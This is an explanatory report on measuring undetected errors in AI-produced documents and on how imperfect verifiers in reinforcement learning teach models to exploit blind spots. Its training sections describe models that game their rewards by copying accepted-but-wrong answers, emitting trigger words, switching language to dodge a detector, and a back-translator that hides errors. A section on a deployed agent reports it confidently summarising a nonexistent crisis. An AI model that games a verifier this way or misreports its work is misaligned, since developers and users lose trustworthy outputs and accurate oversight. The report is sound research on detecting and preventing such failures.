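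The correction fails for errors that the checker never finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 research papers, each contradicting something else in the paper. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. Given only the text, they found 1% and 36% of the altered numbers, respectively, and neither found any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades" in place of "accuracy improves". For reversed trends, $f/r$ would be zero divided by zero, so the company would need another checker to estimate how many remain.

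A detection rate also depends on the prompt. The models in Alharbi's study found 12.1% of all the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt included a sentence about cross-checking. The company would therefore have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

The detection rate also depends on how many errors each document contains. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of planted security weaknesses when each file of C code contained one, but 39% when each contained nine. A company that saves effort by planting nine errors in one contract could therefore get a detection rate that is too low and overestimate how many real errors remain.

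### Why real errors may be harder to find

Planted errors can make a checker look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared planted bugs with real ones written by a language model, in code that describes computer chips. Twelve models reviewed the same designs, once with a real bug and once with a planted one. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). An estimate based on the planted bugs would have been about a third of the true number of misses.

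The suggested explanation is that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, while a model's own bug is part of code generated to look right. The same would apply to contracts. A planted omission might leave a gap in the clause numbering, whereas a model that omits a clause will usually number the remaining ones correctly.

A checker may catch planted errors more often than real ones even when the two look alike. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to recognise planted mistakes in multiplication and Sudoku problems. One model recognised 94% of the planted Sudoku mistakes but only 8% of those that a version of the same model had made itself. In multiplication, the rate fell from 83% to 20% for one model and from 100% to 78% for another, even though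 the program that planted the mistakes could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones exactly.

The difference seems to come from where the mistakes occur. The program put them in random places, but a model makes them where the context misleads it, and the same context may lead a similar model to accept them. The result comes from tiny models on toy problems and applies most directly to checkers trained on planted errors, such as Oksanen's reader for machinery manuals.

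Planted errors are still useful for comparing types of error and for finding checks that don't work at all. In conventional software testing, *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites evidence that for 73% of real faults, tests that exposed the real fault also exposed a planted one. A company can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing errors that its models made in earlier documents.

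### Auditing accepted documents at random

An audit avoids the question of realism, because a person compares a random sample of accepted documents with their sources and looks for real errors. If a share $p$ of the accepted documents is wrong, the chance that $n$ independent samples are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

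If the auditors read 300 documents and find nothing wrong, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so up to 100 of every 10,000 accepted documents could still be wrong. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/300, or 1.6%.

Medical researchers use the same rule to bound the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects as well as how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in document audits too. If auditors notice only 80% of errors, the bound after they find none in 300 documents is 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

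Ruling out rare errors takes very large samples. The last column assumes ten minutes per document.

| Error rate to rule out | Documents to read, all correct | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

Suppose an error in one document in 10,000 causes a €50,000 payment to a stranger's account. The average loss is €5 per document, but a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one of these documents. For an error this rare and costly, the company would do better to check every account number against the supplier list automatically and save the auditors' time for errors that no rule can catch.

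The company can also audit large payments more heavily. The 3/n rule works for subgroups, but $n$ is then the number sampled from that subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 30 of the 300 documents concern large payments, the bound for large payments is about 10%.

The samples must also be independent. If errors cluster by batch and the 300 documents come from only ten batches, the audit provides little more information than ten documents would.

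An audit can show whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose the checker flags 500 of 10,000 documents, 120 of them rightly, and finds 60% of planted errors. The estimate is then 200 wrong documents, of which 80 are among the 9,500 that passed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the general relation. If $e$ is the share of all documents that are wrong, $r$ the share of those that the checker flags, and $b$ the share of all documents that it flags, then

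$$\text{error rate among accepted documents} = e\,\frac{1-r}{1-b} = 0.02 \times \frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 0.84\%.$$

At this rate, an audit of 600 accepted documents should find about five errors. If it finds 15, the error rate is closer to 2.5%, so about 238 wrong documents passed. The checker then caught only 120 of 358, or 34%, and the planted errors were too easy. (Developers can use similar audits to correct a reward during training.)

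### Comparing the findings of two checkers

Two checkers that read the same documents allow an estimate without planted errors or an audit. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are common to both lists. The second checker found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all errors, its 24 finds imply a total of 40:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40.$$

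Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of errors that each checker found, and $m$ is the number that both found. Together the checkers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain undetected. Biologists estimate animal populations this way from two rounds of trapping, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses applying the method to defects that two inspectors find.

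With such small numbers, the estimate is uncertain. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies a version with a small-sample correction to the results of two classifiers. In this example, the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{31 \times 25}{19} - 1 \approx 39.8,$$

with a 95% interval from about 34 to 45. Since 36 errors are already known, the number still unseen could be anything from 0 to about 9.

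A more serious problem is that models often miss the same errors. Suppose the documents contain 60 errors, including 20 that neither checker can detect. If the checkers independently find 75% and 60% of the other 40, they again report 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common. The estimate is still 4 unseen errors, but the true number is 24, and no one could detect the difference from the three counts alone.

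Song's experiment can test the method because the number of planted errors is known. In one pair of reviews, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors, but there were 150. The two models had found 85 different errors, so the formula would have predicted 17 undetected errors when there were 65. Two sessions of Claude found 64 errors between them, and Song's counts imply an estimate below 80 for that pair.

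A program matched the models' comments to the planted errors, and Song did not check its matches by hand. The program compared keywords with a list in Korean and may have missed correct comments in English, so the exact counts are doubtful.

If some errors are harder to find than others, the estimate will be too low, even if no error is impossible to find. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had models search 20 software projects for 2,457 bugs that maintainers later fixed. GPT-5.6 Luna searched each project nine times. Other models found 87% of the bugs that Luna found every time, but only 5% of those it never found. The bugs that two such checkers both find are mostly easy ones, which makes both checkers look more complete than they are.

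The bugs that were hard for the models to find were often omissions, where code failed to handle some kind of input it was supposed to support. Omissions accounted for 18% of the maintainers' fixes but only about 8% of the models' findings. Most of the other bugs the models reported were real, so Paina and colleagues found that the models tended to miss certain kinds of bugs rather than being unable to find bugs in general.

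The formula can also overestimate the number of errors. If one checker compares amounts and the other looks for changes of meaning, few errors will appear on both lists, and dividing by a small $m$ produces a large total. The method is therefore best suited to checkers that look for the same types of error. If the checkers are two similar models, the result is better read as a minimum.

### Eight weeks with a production agent

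Outside experiments, nobody has a list of all the errors present. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a personal-assistant agent in daily use that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and messaged the results to its owner. The agent had 4,286 software tests and 827 *governance checks*, which tested whether 90 declared invariants (rules the running system should always obey) still held.

In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which the automatic indicators showed no problem. In one, a logging fault put error messages into the material a model was supposed to summarise, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Somebody reading the agent's messages discovered roughly 70% of them.

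Wu then reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether governance checks could have prevented or warned of them. The checks already in place would have prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the aspect of the system that failed. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

Wu studied only silent incidents, which left out every fault that a check had stopped, so the zero doesn't mean that the checks were useless. To calculate a detection rate, Wu would also have to count the stopped faults. The 87% is a judgement about repeats of known failures, so it gives no detection rate for new ones.

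For months, 67 of the checks passed without testing anything. The program that ran the checks looked for their code under one field name, but these 67 had their code under another, so it ran an empty instruction for each and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this through *sabotage validation*, which means breaking the system on purpose to see whether a check raises an alarm, then undoing the damage. One new check failed to react, and the cause also affected the others.

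Sabotage validation applies the planted-error method to one check at a time. A single planted error can't measure a detection rate, but it is enough to expose a check that always passes. Sabotage validation has also revealed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

The 60-day incident shows that an investigation can also miss errors. Backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system denied scheduled programs access. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the investigators' software recorded as normal. Wu's tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

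All of this evidence comes from one system on one computer. Its owner and Claude, which helped build and run it, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. Many of the incidents were ordinary operating faults, such as a job that nobody had scheduled, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often models drop or alter content. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days.

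## What training does with errors the verifier accepts

When a company runs a verifier on finished documents, each error it misses does damage once. If developers use the same verifier to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the model can learn to make those errors more often. Training makes whatever the verifier accepts more likely, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

### Eight versions of one payment file

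Developers often carry out RLVR with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward $r_i$, here 1 if it accepts the output and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*:

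$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

4. The program adjusts the model so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight versions of a payment file. Three are correct, three contain a changed digit or lack a supplier, and two don't parse. A verifier that checks only the format accepts six of the eight. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$, so each accepted file has an advantage of $0.25/0.433 \approx +0.58$. A verifier that also detects the corruption accepts three, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

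| Files | Number | Advantage if the verifier misses the corruption | Advantage if it detects the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| Silently corrupted | 3 | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| Unparsable | 2 | −1.73 | −0.77 |

Training with the weaker verifier removes loud errors but reinforces silent ones as strongly as it reinforces correct files. Once all eight files in a group parse, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, so further training on such groups does not reduce the corruption.

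### When reward rises and correctness falls

Rewarding correct and corrupted outputs equally doesn't keep the mix of the two constant. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived how the mix changes in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, for a verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of outputs, and a share $q$ of those are wrong, then the share of all outputs that are correct is $p(1-q)$.

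If training raises $p$ from 60% to 80% while $q$ goes from 50% to 55%, correct outputs increase from 30% to 36%. If $q$ goes to 70% instead, they fall to 24%, although the reward has risen by the same amount. Writing $\dot{p}$ and $\dot{q}$ for the rates of change, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more outputs overall. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls at some point in training if and only if this inequality holds at some point. The proof covers idealised training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

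The wrong share can grow because common outputs influence training more than rare ones. In the simplest case, a model has one correct output with probability $p_G$, one accepted but wrong output with probability $p_H$, and one rejected output, and training can adjust the score of each separately. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

If the wrong output has a probability of 40% and the correct one 30%, training raises the wrong one's probability relative to the correct one's. If the probabilities are swapped, training lowers it. In a real network, the starting probabilities alone don't determine the result because the outputs share parameters. A change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more, or may work against them.

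### The last two digits of twelve

Moya and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each 1 or 2 with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the input 122112 becomes 122121121221. The verifier compared only the last two of the twelve digits with the right answer, so for this input it accepted any answer ending in 21.

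Each prompt also contained a misleading hint, which was an answer with the right last pair but a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. The table gives the results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

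| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted answers | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of them | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

During GRPO training, the model lost almost all of its ability to answer correctly, but a developer who saw only the acceptance rate would have concluded that training had nearly perfected it. A second starting mixture led to the same result, with 98.8% of answers accepted and 0.5% correct.

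The experiment made it very easy for the model to find wrong answers that the verifier would accept. Every prompt supplied one, the model had been trained to copy it, and wrong accepted answers already outnumbered correct ones. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the starting share of wrong outputs among those accepted. Correctness fell throughout when the share was 50%, rose and later fell at 30%, and rose for the whole recorded period at 10%. The language-model result therefore shows how badly training can go wrong, but not how often it does so in practice.

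### Auditing outputs during training

More logging would not have revealed the problem. Two tasks can have the same prompts, verifier and rewards even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training then makes the same updates and produces the same log for both. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to this log can reliably distinguish the two tasks, and that no correction based on it alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. Extra knowledge of the task removes this limit. For a payment file, the original invoices would be enough.

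The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers. When an audited answer is wrong, the training program computes the change to the model that would make that answer more likely, then applies the opposite change. If auditors read a random quarter of the accepted answers, each error they find counts four times, to account for errors in the answers they didn't read. If they audit every accepted answer and the correction has the right strength, this amounts to rewarding only correct answers.

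The researchers also tried a refined version that first removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. After five rounds, it reached 85.0% correctness on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the plain version, but its final correctness was no higher. When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, the refined version ended at 95.2% after an average of only 72 audits per run.

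These audits were perfect because a program could calculate every right answer. Human auditors miss some errors, and training would continue to reward any kind of error they never recognise. The methods in the last section can estimate how much the auditors miss. Reading 72 contracts also takes far longer than comparing 72 strings of digits, though perhaps not too long for a developer training a model for a whole company.

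### Random mistakes and blind spots

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three tests each and corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, they reversed all the results for a group of outputs with probability $f$, making a fresh random choice each time the problem came up. They then evaluated the trained model with accurate tests.

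Without corruption, the model averaged 0.890 in two late evaluations. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average fell by less than one percentage point, and at 30% it fell by about two. At 40%, performance dropped substantially. These averages are uncertain because the evaluations used only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The advantage formula explains why the model could still learn. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage and leaves its size alone, so the average advantage over many groups is

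$$(1-f)A_i - fA_i = (1-2f)A_i.$$

With $f = 0.2$, a correct payment file that should get +1.29 gets it four times in five and −1.29 the rest of the time. The average is +0.77, so training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. (Many training programs limit the size of each update, in which case the formula is only approximate.)

A verifier that consistently accepts one kind of error affects training differently from one that makes as many mistakes at random. In the group of eight, the weaker verifier accepted three of the five wrong files, a false-accept rate of 60%. Had it accepted 60% of wrong files at random, a corrupted file would have earned 0.6 on average and a correct one 1, so training would have favoured the correct files. But it accepted all three corrupted files and rejected both unparsable ones, so corrupted files earned 1, the same as correct ones. As training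 removes the unparsable files, the false-accept rate rises from 60% to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also say they have not established how accurate a verifier must be, or whether false accepts are generally worse than false rejects. The pattern of errors seemed to matter even when the errors were random. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of individual outputs gave a final score of 0.863, while reversing those of whole groups gave 0.883, though the first figure comes from only two runs.

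The researchers also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score during training was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. In the run with the smaller judge, the judge's reward kept rising while the model did worse on the accurate tests. This pattern would fit a blind spot in the judge, but the researchers did only one run per judge, so they couldn't establish the cause.

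In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced faults into the verifier one at a time.

| Fault in the verifier | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
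| Moderate random errors | Rose more slowly but ended about as high |
| Accepted answers close to the right one | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepted close answers on one side only | Ended lower than with the two-sided fault |
| Accepted any output containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepted any output containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The second fault resembles a loose tolerance on amounts. A tolerance of 10%, one of the settings they tried, would accept €1,430 in place of €1,480. By about training step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all outputs received the same reward and the model had little to learn from. The one-sided version accepted a smaller range of wrong answers, so its false-accept rate was lower at the start, but it did more harm, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.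 Ranking the two faults by their false-accept rates before training would have put them in the wrong order.

The two keywords had different effects because a model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, whereas the model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and then made up its result. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token phrases as triggers and found that the most harmful were common before training and appeared mostly in wrong answers. Phrases that appeared mostly in wrong answers but were rare tended to disappear. By this reasoning, though the researchers did not test it, a verifier that accepts tables with missing rows would be dangerous for training on long tables, since models already drop rows often and such a table is never correct.

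Using an accurate verifier on one step in ten mostly fixed the early plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using one on every second step.

Some consistent blind spots do little damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which incomplete programming tests accepted some wrong programs. Training reward was 8.37 points too high, but accuracy on held-out tests was unaffected, and the false accepts did not increase over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce an error that the verifier accepts, and less on how often the verifier errs at first.

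### Which results hold for other models

The advantage formula applies to any model, but how fast a particular model drifts towards corrupted outputs and how much random error it tolerates have to be measured. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

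Models differ in how well they tolerate random errors in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave some training problems wrong reference answers and found that the effect depended on the subject as well as the model. Qwen models still learned well in mathematics and science, but on puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points), their performance on new problems fell once half or more of the answers were wrong. Llama's performance fell at the same level in mathematics. The likely reason is that Qwen had been trained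 on far more mathematics before reinforcement learning began. When Rahman and colleagues first trained a small Llama model on additional mathematical text and worked solutions, it learned from noisy rewards too.

Llama's training reward rose similarly whether the reference answers were right or mostly wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising them. The rising reward was therefore no more informative than in the twelve-digit experiment.

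Good results from Qwen can also be misleading. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Because random rewards can produce most of the gain, a good Qwen score on that test is weak evidence that a verifier is accurate enough.

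Errors that the verifier accepts have damaged training in more than one model family. Both Qwen and OLMo stalled or collapsed when trained with the faults that Egashira and colleagues introduced. But none of these training experiments used long documents or payment files.

### When the verifier rejects correct outputs

A stricter verifier catches more silent errors but will usually reject more correct outputs as well. Suppose the verifier for the eight payment files now catches every corrupted file, but also rejects two of the three correct ones because they give the amount as "1480" instead of "1480.00". The one accepted file gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training discourages the two rejected correct files as much as the corrupted ones. If the verifier rejected the third correct file too, all eight advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing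 from the group.

Such false rejects are common in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which Xu and colleagues checked 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the reference in language, format or notation. The final score was 51.82 when the false rejects were left in during training, compared with 54.46 after the researchers repaired them.

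When a verifier consistently rejects some kind of correct answer, a model can often learn to avoid the rejection, though not always in a way the developer wants. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models improved at arithmetic after a delay. Similarly, a verifier that rejected any rewording of a contract could teach a model to leave difficult clauses unchanged. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, changing style doesn't help, and the model stops improving in that subject.

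For random errors, a simple measure combines both kinds of mistake:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-accept rate} - \text{false-reject rate}.$$

In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to $J$, so learning stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when $J$ is negative. Suppose a loose check accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones, so $J = 0.65$. A stricter check that accepts 10% and rejects 35% has a $J$ of 0.55, so the model would learn more slowly. But if the loose check's false accepts are all files with a missing supplier, the model can learn to leave suppliers out, and the stricter check is better despite the slower training.

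False accepts seem somewhat more harmful than false rejects, even when the errors are random. In an experiment by Rad and colleagues that the review cites, two verifiers had a $J$ of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were accurate.

Making a verifier accept fewer wrong outputs can make it reject more correct ones, and vice versa. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of programming tasks in which language models wrote new tests to close loopholes. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. To reduce wrongful rejections, Xu and colleagues had a small model recheck each answer that the rule-based verifier rejected. This raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added only 6% to the time per training step, but they did not report how many wrong answers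 the small model accepted. A developer who changes a verifier should therefore sample both accepted and rejected outputs, and repeat this during training because the model's outputs will change.

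## Rewards that register lost or altered content

If the reward depends only on a payment file's format, a file with a missing supplier gets the same reward as a complete one. A developer can change this by making the reward depend on what the output preserved. The simplest way is to use extraction rules like those described earlier to list the items the output must contain, then have a program count how many are present.

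### Forty items and one missing

Suppose a model must rewrite a contract and keep 40 items in it, such as dates, amounts and account numbers. A judge scores how well the model carried out the task from 0 to 1. Output A keeps all 40 items. Output B reads a little better but is missing an account number.

| Output | Share of items kept | Task quality | Equal-weight average | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
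| A | 40/40 = 1.000 | 0.90 | 0.9500 | 0.90 |
| B | 39/40 = 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.9625 | 0 |

B has the higher average score. Its lead is tiny but can have a large effect, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. In a group with four copies of each output, every B gets an advantage of +1 and every A gets −1, so training would teach the model to give up an account number for slightly better prose.

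A *gated reward* equals the task quality if every critical item is intact and zero otherwise, so A scores higher. The developer could instead keep the average but give more weight to the share of items preserved. Any weight above two thirds would put A ahead, but the weight needed grows with the number of items in the document. With 400 items, one loss lowers the share by only 0.0025, and the weight would have to exceed 95%.

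With the gate, the model may rarely get a reward. If it keeps each item 99% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps every item in 67% of outputs with 40 items but in only 1.8% of outputs with 400. In a group of eight 400-item outputs, all eight get zero 87% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the group. The gate also gives an output that lost one item the same reward as one that lost 300.

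A two-level reward avoids this. An incomplete output scores the fraction of items it kept, and a complete one scores 1 plus its task quality. B then scores 0.975 and A scores 1.90. An output with only 20 of the 40 items scores 0.5, so the model can still learn to lose fewer items.

Neither version prevents false alarms. Suppose the checking program wrongly reports an item as missing 1% of the time, perhaps because it doesn't recognise a date in a new format. About a third of flawless outputs would then fail, as with the forty claims in the earlier example. A single false alarm lowers an output's reward by 0.0125 under the equal-weight average but by the whole 0.90 under the gate. If the alarms come mostly from reworded clauses, the model also learns to stop rewording. The gate should therefore cover only items that a program can check exactly, such as account numbers, and a graded score should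 cover the rest.

### Rewarding a successful round trip

An item list requires someone to decide what matters, whereas a round trip uses the whole original as the reference. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the round trip into a reward for chemical language models. These models translate between molecules and English descriptions, predict the products of reactions, and work back from products to starting materials.

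Let $x$ be a molecule, written as a string of characters, and $y$ the description that the model writes. A frozen copy of the same model, with parameters $\phi$, receives $y$ and an instruction $t_g$ to recover the molecule. It doesn't write anything. A program only calculates how probable the copy considers the original:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\phi(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y, t_g) + \alpha F(y)$$

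Here $L$ is the number of tokens in $x$, and $F(y)$ is 1 if $y$ has a valid format and 0 otherwise. The first term is at most zero and gets closer to zero as the description leaves less doubt about the molecule, so a vague description that fits several molecules gets a lower reward. Calculating a probability is also faster than writing out the molecule. Training took 5 hours 37 minutes, compared with 9 hours 14 minutes for RTMol, a similar method that writes it out.

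The second term works much like the two-level reward. If the first term's lowest value in some trial steps is −6, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 6. As long as the first term doesn't fall below −6 for any later output, a valid output gets at least 0 and an invalid one at most 0, so a good reconstruction can't make up for a bad format. The same construction could protect account numbers if $F$ tested for them, though Kong and colleagues didn't try that.

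They measured how often the full round trip returned exactly the original molecules, using two existing models:

| Round trip | ChemDFM, before | ChemDFM, after | LlaSMol, before | LlaSMol, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the products, then recover the starting materials | 54.7% | 82.1% | 30.4% | 35.2% |
| Describe a molecule, then recover it | 17.0% | 23.9% | 4.1% | 10.5% |
| Work back to the starting materials, then recover the products | 3.2% | 3.3% | 53.5% | 60.5% |

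These figures measure what the training rewarded, so some improvement is unsurprising. Tests in one direction, with known right answers, are better evidence. ChemDFM's share of correct reaction predictions rose from 55.9% to 60.1%, and LlaSMol's from 69.0% to 71.1%. ChemDFM's descriptions improved more, and one measure of their overlap with human-approved references rose from 0.286 to 0.447. The models did get better at the tasks, but some of the larger round-trip gains may come from outputs that happen to be easy for the frozen copy to read.

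Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea for languages with few translated texts. Their model translates an English sentence into, say, Wolof and then back into English. The reward is chrF++, which compares short runs of characters and words in the returned sentence with those in the original:

$$\text{chrF++} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \times R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

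$P$ is the share of the returned sentence's runs that occur in the original, $R$ is the share of the original's runs that the model recovered, and $\beta$ sets how much $R$ counts.

The researchers then scored translations from English against human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The average score across six languages rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller of two models and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger. Ordinary training on the same round trips, without reinforcement learning, raised the averages to 35.2 and 37.2, so the reward itself added only 1.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger.

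The two methods train different steps. Kong and colleagues update the model that writes the first output and keep the inverse step frozen. Attia and Fikri apply the reward to the translation back into English, but they use the same network for both directions, which is presumably why its translations out of English also improved.

Training the forward translation preserves documents more safely than training the back-translation. A model rewarded for its back-translation can raise its score by restoring "must" where the forward translation had weakened it to "should", which is how Oksanen's fine-tuned back-translator hid errors. When the back-translator is frozen, the reward can rise only if the forward translation changes. The changed translation could still encode content in a way that only the model can decode. Attia and Fikri tested for this by having separate language models rate the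 translations, and the ratings for naturalness rose after training in five of the six languages.

Both rewards average over the whole text, so they have the same weakness as the equal-weight average. Suppose an edit of a 1,000-token document loses a three-token account number, and the frozen model's probability for each token falls from nearly 1 to 0.001. The average log-probability drops by about $3 \times 6.9 / 1000 \approx 0.02$. Harmless rewording elsewhere could easily change the average by more.

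### Hiding parts of the history

A round trip doesn't work for a summary, which has no inverse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, instead tested whether a summary helps another model fill gaps in the original. They trained a small summariser, with 2 billion parameters, on recorded histories of agents that searched the web or repaired software. Each training step works as follows:

1. The summariser condenses the part of the history that the agent is about to lose.
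2. A program splits that part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them.
3. A frozen model receives the summary, the visible blocks and the recent context, and tries to write the hidden blocks.
4. A third model compares each attempt with the real block. It estimates the recall $r_i$, which is the share of the real content that the attempt recovered, and the precision $p_i$, the share of the attempt that the real block supports.

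The reward for a summary $S$ is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $|S|$ is the summary's length and $L_{\max}$ is the longest length allowed. If a block contains ten facts and the attempt gives eight, of which six are right, its recall is 0.6 and its precision 0.75. The second term is a length penalty, without which the best summary would be a copy of the history. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a summary that uses half its allowance loses 0.05.

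The program picks the blocks at random, so the summariser can't prepare for particular ones, just as a summariser in real use can't prepare for the next question.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the summaries to a larger agent that had not been involved in the training. The last column of the table comes from a direct test of memory, with questions about long past conversations.

| What the agent had | Web research | Software repair | Past conversations |
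|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| SumOne's summaries | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Summaries from the same small model, untrained | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summaries from the small model, trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

On the two agent tasks, the trained summaries came close to the full history at about a quarter of the cost or less, but they fell far short of it on past conversations. This fits the earlier finding that task scores can hide what compaction loses, since an agent can often look things up again. The last row shows that, as a reward, a judge's rating of the summary did worse in all three columns than a test of what another model could recover from it.

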